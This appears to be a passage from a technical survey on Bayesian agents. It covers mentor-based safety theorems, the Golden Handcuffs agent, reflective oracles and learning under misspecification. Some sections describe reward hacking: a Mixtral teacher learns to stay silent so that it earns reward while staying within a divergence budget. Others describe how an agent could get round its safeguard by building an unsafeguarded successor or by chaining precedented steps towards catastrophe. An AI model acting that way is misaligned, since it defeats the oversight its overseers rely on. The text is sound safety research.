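A program for μ_E runs the program for μ and checks after every action whether E has just happened. Suppose the total running time up to step t may be any fixed multiple of t³. The program makes t checks by then, so each can take up to a fixed multiple of t² operations. All the checks together then take at most a fixed multiple of t³ operations, as does the simulation of μ, so the total is within the limit. The memory limit is easier to meet, because the program can reuse the same memory for each check.

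If the time limit allows any polynomial in t, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time with the permitted memory. If it allows only multiples of t, each check must finish in constant time, which is too short to reread the history. If an event takes too long to check, the class may not contain μ_E, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

The designers therefore need an upper limit on how hard a bad event is to recognise, but they don't have to define the event. Delayed harm makes this harder. An action that will probably cause a disaster next year counts as an event now, but a program that recognises it has to predict the year in between, which may take far more computation than recognising the disaster once it has happened.

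The theorem has two corollaries. First, if a program can check within the limits whether the mentor would ever take a given action, then the probability that the agent avoids every action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Second, with the same probability as in the theorem, the agent has no reason to cause E as a step towards something else, because any plan that includes E has a worst-case value of 0 once E happens.

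### Novelty and the Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a similar theorem without a set of top models. Its agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, and hands control to a mentor when the best available value is −1 or less. The safety theorem uses a universal mixture like AIXI's, so the mixture contains all the false copies.

They measure how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at that moment, without seeing what comes next. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, illustrate it with directions that tell a driver which exit to take on a long road. Saying "the Nth exit" takes about log₂ N bits. "The first exit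 after the first bridge" is equally short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver reaching that exit can't yet know it is the last.

Each program halts at most once on a given history, and fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than ten bits. So even an infinite history has fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below ten.

The safety proof combines any program that simulates a world with any stopping program. The combined program behaves like the first until the second halts, and then gives a reward of −L forever. This takes a fixed number of extra bits, i. Let S(h) be the probability that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of history h. The mixture then gives a probability of at least 2^(−i) · S(h) to receiving −L at every step from now on. In every other case the value is at most 1, so

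best value after h ≤ 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−i) · S(h)

If the probability of permanent loss is one in a thousand, L = 1,999 is enough to lower the best value to −1, and a mentor takes over. The same bound applies after an action, so the agent never chooses an action that leads to such a moment when a better action is available.

Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognises E. A program that halts the first time E happens is only slightly longer. This gives the safety condition: if

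L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the universal machine, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does.

With a larger L, one precedent may not be enough for the agent to cause E. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem ensures that only a mentor can cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E. This gives some protection against the agent copying a single lucky experiment.

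Unlike the earlier bound, this condition has no failure probability and doesn't depend on w(μ). Every world in the mixture has a copy that ends in −L, so the copies keep their share of the weight whichever worlds the evidence favours. The safety proof doesn't require μ to be in the class. If μ were missing, the agent might perform badly or constantly hand control to its mentors, but its own policy still wouldn't cause E first.

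### How the penalty slows learning

Each extra bit in K(E) doubles the required L. In the performance bound, most of the terms that grow with the number of steps T are roughly proportional to L², so doubling L makes the main part of the bound four times larger. (Another term grows like L³ but doesn't depend on T.) The bound is informative only when it is below T. Because the main part grows like T^(2/3), reaching that point takes 64 times as many steps for each extra bit.

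The figures in the table are for γ = 0.9, one mentor and a true model of weight 2^(−100). They leave out C, so the real figures are higher if C is positive.

| K(E) in bits | Required L | Upper bound on expected safety handovers | Steps before the performance bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 710,000 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 7 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^61 |

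The agent may learn much faster than these bounds guarantee, but a larger L makes it more cautious because it could lose more without gaining more. The pessimistic agent has a similar problem. If prior weights depend on description length, c_E is roughly 2^(−K(E)), so 1 − β must halve for each extra bit in the description of E or μ.

### The same copies in an imitator

Models that change their behaviour after an event make these two agents cautious but make a Bayesian imitator permissive. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way of training language models. Developers reward the model for good answers but limit how far its behaviour can move from a base policy that imitates people, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

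Suppose the base policy is a Bayesian mixture over all computable demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the mixture contains a copy that behaves identently until E happens and then maximises reward. If the copy takes 30 more bits to describe than the original, then just after E first happens, the mixture gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−30). An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour while diverging from the base policy by about 30 bits in total, even if the real demonstrators would never behave that way.

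More training data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, an agent played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the allowance, but staying silent after that added little divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 88.7 per cent of comparisons. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture, but the result shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour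 that people would rarely show, with little divergence from the original model.

The pessimistic imitator from the previous section avoids this problem. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, so if the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. This guarantee requires the class to contain the true demonstrator, with enough weight to be kept, but it doesn't require any false models. However, Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate this imitator.

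### What the precedent rule blocks and what it misses

The Golden Handcuffs agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. If a short program could recognise the first cure for a disease, and no mentor could find the cure, the safety theorem implies that the agent wouldn't find it either. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this can prevent superhuman results. More capable or adventurous mentors would help, but every precedent they set removes a restriction on the agent.

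The theorem may not cover complicated catastrophes. A program that recognises "everyone dies" from camera images and network traffic could be very long, even though the phrase is short. If the program took 1,000 bits, L would have to be at least about 10^301. The agent may still be safe if every route to the catastrophe first passes through a simpler unprecedented event, such as its first connection to an outside network, because a mentor would have to take that step. But the agent could also reach the catastrophe through a series of steps that each have a precedent.

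The mentors must be safe. They need to know a safe action whenever they are in control, but they don't need to recognise every catastrophe. Finding a safe action may be hard if the agent or another mentor has already put them in an unfamiliar situation.

Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The theorem rules out creating a successor if a short program can recognise the act and no mentor has done anything that the program would also recognise. But a mentor who regularly writes and runs software may already have set a precedent for the steps involved.

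## Worlds that contain the agent and others like it

The learning guarantees for AIXI, Thompson sampling and the agents with mentors assume that the true environment μ is in the model class. Even the class of all computable worlds leaves out many worlds that contain an agent as powerful as the learner, so this assumption can fail when the learner faces such an agent.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

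A program can approximate AIXI's mixture ξ from below, but AIXI's actions are harder to compute. AIXI must find the action with the highest value under ξ, and a program can approximate these values only with an unknown error, so the action that looks best may keep changing as the calculation continues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not lower semicomputable, and not even limit computable unless it may choose an action within some small margin of the best.

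Suppose two AIXI agents share a world. Each is part of the other's environment, so a program for that environment would have to reproduce an AIXI's choices. No program can do this, so neither agent's model class contains the true environment. The merging theorem therefore does not apply, and the agents' forecasts need not converge to the truth, though they may in particular cases. For example, if one agent presses the same button forever, the other has a computable model that predicts this, and the regret bound ensures that the second agent predicts almost as well as that model. But no theorem guarantees that an AIXI will behave so simply.

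Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can hold every possible version of it in mind, and never has to think about their own brain. An agent that is part of its world has none of these advantages.

One could try to remove the boundary between agent and environment by treating the agent's actions as more data to predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such an agent, joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if a single program had produced them all. But its actions still come from planning with an incomputable mixture, so no model in the class generates the true sequence. Since little is known about these actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

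In that case, joint AIXI can fail to learn a world where the reward is a copy of the last action, 0 or 1. This is the earlier puzzle about repeated bits, with actions as the odd bits and rewards as the even ones. For some action sequences, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct rewards tends to zero. AIXI's usual mixture keeps this probability above a positive constant, because it takes the actions as given and has the copying world in its class. Normalising the joint mixture solves the problem for deterministic worlds. The failure may never occur, since joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions.

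### An agent smaller than its world

A finite agent with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states. A world that contains this memory and one more bit has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each state of the world.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are themselves part of a computation. One example is an agent in Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where each cell turns black or white according to a fixed rule about itself and its eight neighbours. The agent is a pattern that occupies finitely many cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there is some behaviour it can't produce. Making the agent larger raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

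The agent's class may contain the true world-model even if the world is enormous, because a model is a rule and the rule may be short, as in the Game of Life. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the exact physics and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. Bayes' rule requires the exact probability that each model gives to the data, so an agent that can't calculate those probabilities may not give the true model the right weight, even if its class contains that model. The calculation is especially hard when the model includes the agent, because a detailed simulation of the world would have to include the agent running the simulation.

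### Beliefs about players who have beliefs

Game theorists encountered the problem of equally powerful agents in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other. Each player has a prior over a class of policies that the others might follow, and plays a best response, which is a policy that maximises expected reward under those beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. Without such a class, a player may follow a policy that the others have ruled out.

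Demski and Garrabrant point out that realisability is harder to achieve in a game than for a single learner. For a single learner, the assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent, while in a game it may lead to a contradiction. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict the other better than chance and use their predictions to win.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. They play forever with a discount factor of 0.9. The class consists of trigger policies. The policy T₁₀, for example, cooperates for ten steps and then defects forever, or starts defecting sooner if the opponent does. The policy T∞ defects only after the opponent has defected.

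Suppose a player believes that the opponent follows either T₁₀ or T∞. If the probability of T₁₀ is above about 0.85, the best response is T₉, which defects at step 10, one step before the opponent would. If the probability is lower, the best response is T∞. Both responses are in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the best response is a trigger policy whatever the prior, so two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

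They add that the class stops working if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose the player now considers T₁₀ and tit-for-tat equally likely. From step 10 onwards, no policy in the enlarged class is worth more than 0.411. But a policy outside the class can get 0.416 by defecting at step 10, cooperating for the next two steps, and continuing to cooperate only if the opponent has started cooperating again. This works because tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating after the player does.

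*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing policy does not solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which may now be outside the class. Adding that response changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. The class therefore has to contain the best responses from the start.

### Convergence to equilibrium

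In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the policies that the others actually follow. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing policy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players come to play almost as in such an equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the theorem's conditions:

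- The players repeat the same game forever.
- Each player knows their own rewards and sees everyone's past actions.
- Each player believes that the others choose their policies independently, and plays a best response to these beliefs.
- The true distribution over histories is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs.

Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

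The proof uses merging. Once a player's forecasts are nearly correct, a best response to them is nearly a best response to what the others really do. The forecasts may still be wrong about what would follow a move the player never makes, so the theorem establishes only that play resembles an equilibrium. For instance, two players might each cooperate because they fear endless punishment, even if neither would really punish the other. Their play is the same as in an equilibrium where the threats are real.

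### Two impossibility results

For two decades, researchers knew only small classes that satisfied the last condition, and several results suggested that large ones might not exist. John Nachbar's results, from 1997 and 2005, concern games such as matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar showed that in such games no class has all of these properties:

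- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose every action has more than some fixed probability under the random policy.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see when the player who wants the coins to match follows a deterministic policy, π. The second property ensures that the class contains an opponent who always shows the opposite of what π shows. The first ensures that the matching player learns to predict this opponent and should then win, but π loses to this opponent every time. The argument resembles Putnam's, with an opponent in place of the sequence constructed to defeat the predictor. The third property extends the argument to random policies by supplying a deterministic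 policy to use in their place.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, rational players randomise only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected rewards under their beliefs. Foster and Young changed the rewards by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, so an exact tie has probability zero and rational players don't randomise. If they also learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other's fixed choices, which is impossible. So with probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor converge to an equilibrium.

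### An oracle for questions about itself

If two players try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither calculation ever finishes. An oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer, could replace the simulation. But as Kusum explains, an ordinary oracle leads to the same problem at a higher level, because programs that use the oracle can't compute the best predictor for such programs.

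Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this hierarchy. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks:

Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?

The program T may use random bits and may query the same oracle. The oracle must return "yes" if the probability that T outputs 1 is above p, and "no" if the probability that T outputs 0 is above 1 − p. In every other case it may return either answer, possibly at random.

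This freedom prevents contradictions. Take a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability of a "yes", so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q:

- If q is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the answer should always be "no" and q should be 0.
- If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the answer should always be "yes" and q should be 1.
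- If q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules then allow either answer, so there is no contradiction.

An oracle with fixed answers would fail here, but one that flips a fair coin succeeds.

The oracle must also handle programs that may never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. This turns the semimeasure into a probability measure and keeps the oracle from revealing whether programs halt. Leike and colleagues prove that nobody can use the oracle to solve the halting problem.

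### Why a consistent oracle exists

The oracle has to satisfy its rules for every query at once. It can be described by a table that lists its probability of answering "yes" to each query. Any such table fixes how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. A table is a reflective oracle if its answers are correct for the behaviour it produces.

In the example above, the only correct entry is q = 1/2. If the table could contain only 0s and 1s, entering either one would make the other correct. Allowing every probability in between makes a correct entry possible. A fixed-point theorem of the kind used to prove that Nash equilibria exist then shows that some table is correct for all queries at once.

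That proof gives no way to find the table. Leike and colleagues give a search that approaches one:

1. List all possible queries in order.
2. At level k, consider tables for only the first k queries, with entries that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are finitely many of these, for example 729 at level 3.
3. Run the programs in these queries for k steps each, and discard any table that their outputs contradict.
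4. Extend a surviving table to the next level. If no extension survives, go back and try another.

A rounded version of a true reflective oracle survives at every level, so the search never runs out of tables. Each entry converges, so the oracle is limit computable, although a table may survive for a million levels before a slow program rules it out.

### A class that contains its own best responses

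Now let the class consist of all policies that a program can compute with the help of one particular reflective oracle. It includes every computable policy. It also includes best responses to beliefs over the class, because a program with the oracle can find them as follows:

1. It finds the probability of an opponent's next action by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty queries narrow it down to about one part in a million.
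2. It combines these probabilities into a mixture over the class and estimates the value V of each action. Discounting lets it ignore the distant future.
3. To compare actions a and b, it builds another program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(a) − V(b))/2, and asks whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is "yes" and the player takes a.

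The last step is necessary because estimates alone can never confirm an exact tie. In a tie, either action is optimal, and the oracle may choose between them at random. This is how players who only maximise expected reward can randomise in matching pennies.

The class avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property. The class contains a policy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each disagrees with this policy at some step.

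The reply to Foster and Young is weaker. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the class is countable, so it can't include rewards altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the mixture so that two actions have exactly equal values. But excluding almost all of Foster and Young's games does not show that the players would learn to predict each other in those games.

### Known and unknown games

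Leike and colleagues mainly studied players who don't know what game they are in. These players use Thompson sampling because a Bayes-optimal player may stop exploring too soon.

For known games, they suggested that reflective oracles satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but they did not prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, prove it. They construct a policy ζ in the class that dominates every policy in the class. If every player uses ζ to forecast each opponent and plays a best response, all of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Wyeth and colleagues also correct the earlier claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

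| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What players know | Their own rewards and everyone's past actions | Only that a program with the oracle can compute their environment |
| How they act | Best response to beliefs over the class | Thompson sampling |
| What the proof needs | Absolute continuity | The true environment in the class with positive weight |
| Result | With probability 1, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 |

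In the unknown game, the players don't have to know that other players exist, and the game doesn't have to repeat. As before, the result compares policies only from the present history onwards.

The result for unknown games also requires that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can calculate them to any accuracy. Solomonoff's weights may sum to less than 1, in which case a Thompson sampler could fail to draw a model.

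Agents can reach an equilibrium without reaching a good outcome. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that also predict themselves

These players model each other but still treat their own actions as free choices made from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that use a single mixture to predict both their own actions and their observations. Each model in the class is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment.

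When a world contains agents similar to itself, an agent's own choice can be evidence about what the others will choose. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can reason that the other will probably do the same, which makes cooperation the better choice. Such agents converge to an equilibrium in which each does best according to its own beliefs about these similarities. This differs from a Nash equilibrium of the same game, in which both would defect.

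The paper shows that reflective oracles also solve this version of the grain of truth problem, and it introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers questions about the mixture's forecasts rather than about individual programs, and it doesn't assign the missing probability of unfinished programs to arbitrary outputs. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

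### How far the solution reaches

With reflective oracles, realisability can hold even when a world contains several equally powerful learners. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embedded agency. Because some reflective oracles are limit computable, a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to this agent's behaviour. Researchers have shown the same for the original AIXI only by allowing a margin of error.

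However, all the players must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they may complete an unfinished program's probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Real agents, like real predictors, have to stop calculating at some point. The proofs then no longer guarantee that their policies are close to best responses or that their beliefs allow for the others' policies. Demski and Garrabrant object similarly that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so the theory doesn't describe an agent that is smaller than its world.

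This may explain why researchers disagree about whether the problem is solved. Wyeth and colleagues say they have solved it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write that it remains open despite progress with reflective oracles, because nobody has found a "general and natural" class that contains its own learners. They argue that realisability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. The reflective class is a counterexample if agents may use an incomputable oracle, but not if they must finish their calculations in a limited time.

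## What a Bayesian agent does when the true world is missing

The true environment μ may be missing from the model class because the agent has to be computable, or because the world contains the agent. The agent can still apply Bayes' rule, and its posterior weights still add up to 1, but evidence only shifts weight between false models.

### Two pairs of false coins

Suppose somebody flips a fair coin, and the agent has only two models, with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 and equal prior weights. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin, and each tail divides them by three. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 640 million to one in favour of the 0.4 coin.

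The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each model from the truth predicts this result. For a model with heads probability q it is

½ ln(0.5/q) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − q))

which is 0.020 nats for the 0.4 coin and 0.223 for the 0.8 coin. The logarithm of the odds grows on average by the difference, about 0.203 per flip, so the weight of the 0.4 coin tends to 1. The agent's probability of heads therefore tends to 0.4. Its squared error tends to 0.01 per flip instead of zero, so the total error is infinite.

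Now give the agent models of 0.25 and 0.75 instead. Both are 0.144 nats from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin and each tail divides them by three, so with equal prior weights

odds = 3^(heads − tails)

The number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk. With probability 1 it returns to zero infinitely often, but after n flips its typical size is about √n. Whenever it is at least 5 in either direction, the agent gives one of the coins a probability above 99 per cent. The agent is this confident with probability 0.96 after 10,000 flips and 0.996 after a million. Although its first forecast, a probability of 1/2, was exactly right, it keeps switching for ever between near-certainty in one false model and near-certainty in the other.

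Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that when two false models are equally far from the truth, each should end up with a probability near 1/2. The paper considers a fair coin and two hypotheses, each covering a range of biases. One range lies above 1/2 and the other below it, with a gap around 1/2. Autzen proves that after many flips, the probability of either hypothesis is close to 0 or close to 1, with equal chances. (The paper describes this as convergence in probability, but only the distribution converges, since any single run keeps switching.)

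Exact ties are unusual, but near-ties can cause the same trouble for a long time. If the models are 0.25 and 0.74, the 0.74 coin is slightly closer to the truth, and the agent eventually settles on it. But after 1,000 flips there is still a 30 per cent chance that the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of the 0.25 coin. After 100,000 flips that chance is below one in 10,000.

### When the posterior settles on the nearest models

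Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the models with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. The set may have several members, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior weights within it never converge.

Berk's theorem covers independent observations and places fairly strong restrictions on the models. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to much larger classes, provided the class is not too complex and the prior gives enough weight to models near the best one. An agent's observations usually depend on earlier ones, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) covers that case.

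For a finite class, Shalizi's main condition is that each model's average extra log loss relative to the truth converges to a fixed number, its divergence rate. If a model's rate exceeds the lowest by r, its weight shrinks roughly like e^(−rt) over t observations. The condition can fail when the frequencies in the data never settle. In the sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the share of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the average losses of the 0.25 and 0.75 coins never converge, and neither coin is closer to the truth in the long run.

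An infinite class needs a further condition, because new false models can keep dominating the posterior. Shalizi's example is a class that contains, for every finite string, a model that repeats that string forever. Whatever the data so far, one of these models fits them perfectly. It will probably fail soon, but then a model with a longer string replaces it. The prior must give very little weight to models like these, whose early success is weak evidence of long-run accuracy. How little weight is enough depends on the true process, so one cannot check the condition from the prior alone.

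These conditions can fail in ordinary statistics. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted simple regression models with constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters.

Even when the posterior settles, its confidence may be misplaced. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), the data have a variance of 2, but every model is a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The agent becomes certain of the model centred on zero, and more data can't correct the variance because every model has the same one. The agent gives a probability of 5 per cent to values more than 1.96 from zero, but they occur 17 per cent of the time.

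### Good predictions and bad decisions

The regret bound from the theory of prediction still holds when the true world is missing from the class, because it holds on every sequence, but it only compares the mixture with the models in the class. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) finds that for smooth classes, such as coins of any bias, the regret against the best model in the class is about the same whether or not the class contains the truth. But a predictor can match the best false model and still be a poor guide to action.

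The harm a false belief does depends on the decision the agent faces. Suppose the agent that considers only coins with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 is guessing flips of a fair coin, and earns 1 for each correct guess. Its beliefs swing between the two coins, but it loses nothing, because every guess about a fair coin is equally good. Now suppose it can earn 0.7 on any flip by declining to guess. It usually guesses anyway, because it is almost certain of one coin and so expects to earn 0.75. Those guesses earn 0.5 on average.

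The model nearest to the true world in KL divergence can also lead to a worse action than a more distant model would. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a bus, which always gives a reward of 0.8, and a train, which gives 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. Whichever it takes, the agent finds out whether the train was late and whether it rained. Rain and delays are independent, and rain doesn't affect the reward.

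| | Chance of delay | Chance of rain | KL divergence from the truth (nats) | Expected reward from the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "Punctual" model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.9 |
| "Rainy" model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.7 |

The posterior settles on the punctual model, so the agent takes the train every day and earns 0.7 on average. Using the rainy model, it would have taken the bus and earned 0.8. Log loss counts errors about both rain and delays, but only delays affect the reward. Exploration would not help, since the agent already sees everything relevant every day.

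In most problems the agent's actions also affect what it sees. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling with two slot machines and two false models that recommend different machines. They proved that three patterns are possible. To illustrate them, suppose one model predicts an average payout of 1 from the left machine and 0 from the right, and the other predicts the reverse. Individual payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

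| True average payouts (left, right) | What the posterior does | Long-run loss per play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | Settles on the model that recommends the left machine | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | Settles on either model, depending on chance | 0.3 or 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | Never settles | 0.05 |

In the second row, each machine's payouts support the model that recommends it, so the agent may play the worse machine forever. In the third row, each machine pays less than expected, and its payouts support the other model. On average, playing the left-hand machine shifts the log odds by 0.3 towards the model that recommends the right-hand machine, and playing the right-hand machine shifts them back by 0.1. These effects balance when the agent plays the left-hand machine a quarter of the time, which lowers its average payout by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 per play.

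### Which steps of the proofs fail

The proof that the true model μ keeps its weight relies on its inverse weight being a martingale, meaning that the average inverse weight stays constant when μ generates the data. This average need not stay constant for a false model. For example, the inverse weight of the 0.75 coin starts at 2 and moves to either 4/3 or 4 after one fair flip, for an average of 2.67. The weight of this coin comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

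The conclusion can still hold when the proof fails. When the rival is the 0.8 coin, the weight of the 0.4 coin tends to 1 with probability 1, even though the expected inverse of that weight also rises, to about five million after 100 flips, because of a few very unusual runs. Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, developed another martingale method that works for some false models. Dai and colleagues point out that the method's main condition excludes problems like the slot machines, where actions determine what the agent observes.

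Merging requires absolute continuity, which can hold when μ is missing but fails for both pairs of coins. The fair coin gives probability 1 to the share of heads tending to 1/2, and both mixtures give it probability 0, so the total variation distance between the fair coin and either mixture over the whole future stays at 1. Without merging, the agent may also be permanently wrong about its own rewards, as on the train, where it keeps expecting 0.9 and getting 0.7.

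**Thompson sampling.** The optimality proof in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the assumption that μ is in the class three times. First, the posterior weights converge under the agent's own beliefs, and dominance extends this to the real data. Second, the true model keeps enough weight for the agent to keep drawing it. Third, the forecasts for the agent's own policy become accurate. When μ is missing, the conclusion can fail as well as the proof, since in two of the three slot-machine cases the agent can lose a fixed amount per play forever.

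Cohen and Hutter's comparison with a mentor requires the top models to become accurate and the agent to keep drawing the true world-model when it decides whether to ask the mentor. Suppose the mentor always takes the bus. Once the punctual model has more than a fraction β of the weight, it is the pessimistic agent's only top model. The agent then expects a reward of 0.9 from the train and 0.8 from following the mentor, so it never asks, and it gets 0.1 less reward than the mentor every day.

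The safety bound limits the probability that the agent causes an unprecedented event E. It has w(μ) in its denominator, so it gives no limit if w(μ) is zero. The proof fails at the step that puts a lower limit on the weight of μ. Another step still holds, which is that until E happens, the weight of each model ν relative to its copy ν_E, which predicts zero reward after E, stays the same.

That step is enough for a different bound if every model in the class has its own copy with at least a fraction c of the model's weight. The copies then always hold at least c/(1 + c) of the total weight before E. The models outside the top set hold less than 1 − β, so if 1 − β is no larger than c/(1 + c), at least one copy is always in the top set. The agent then never causes E first, whether or not μ is in the class. This is essentially why the safety result for the Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't require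 μ to be in the class either. However, every model must have such a copy, whereas the original theorem requires one only for μ.

Demski and Garrabrant ask whether AIXI performs well without realisability and answer that nobody knows. The existing results about its actions assume realisability, so we can't use them to predict whether AIXI would do well or badly without it.

### Whether a close model is enough

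For prediction, a good approximation is largely enough, even if no model is exactly true. As with the mixture over decimal coin biases, if a model in the class has an average divergence of h from the truth per step, the mixture's average divergence is eventually about h or less. Shalizi also bounds the error at each late step. Under his conditions, no probability for the next symbol is wrong by more than 2√h in the limit, where h is the lowest divergence rate in the class. For the 0.4 coin, the bound is 0.29 and the actual error is 0.1.

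The lowest divergence rate can be zero even if every model is false. Shalizi's example is a process that produces ones only in blocks of even length, so predicting the next symbol may require counting back arbitrarily far. Every model in the class has a finite memory and is therefore wrong. But models with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the true process, and the mixture's next-symbol forecasts converge to the truth.

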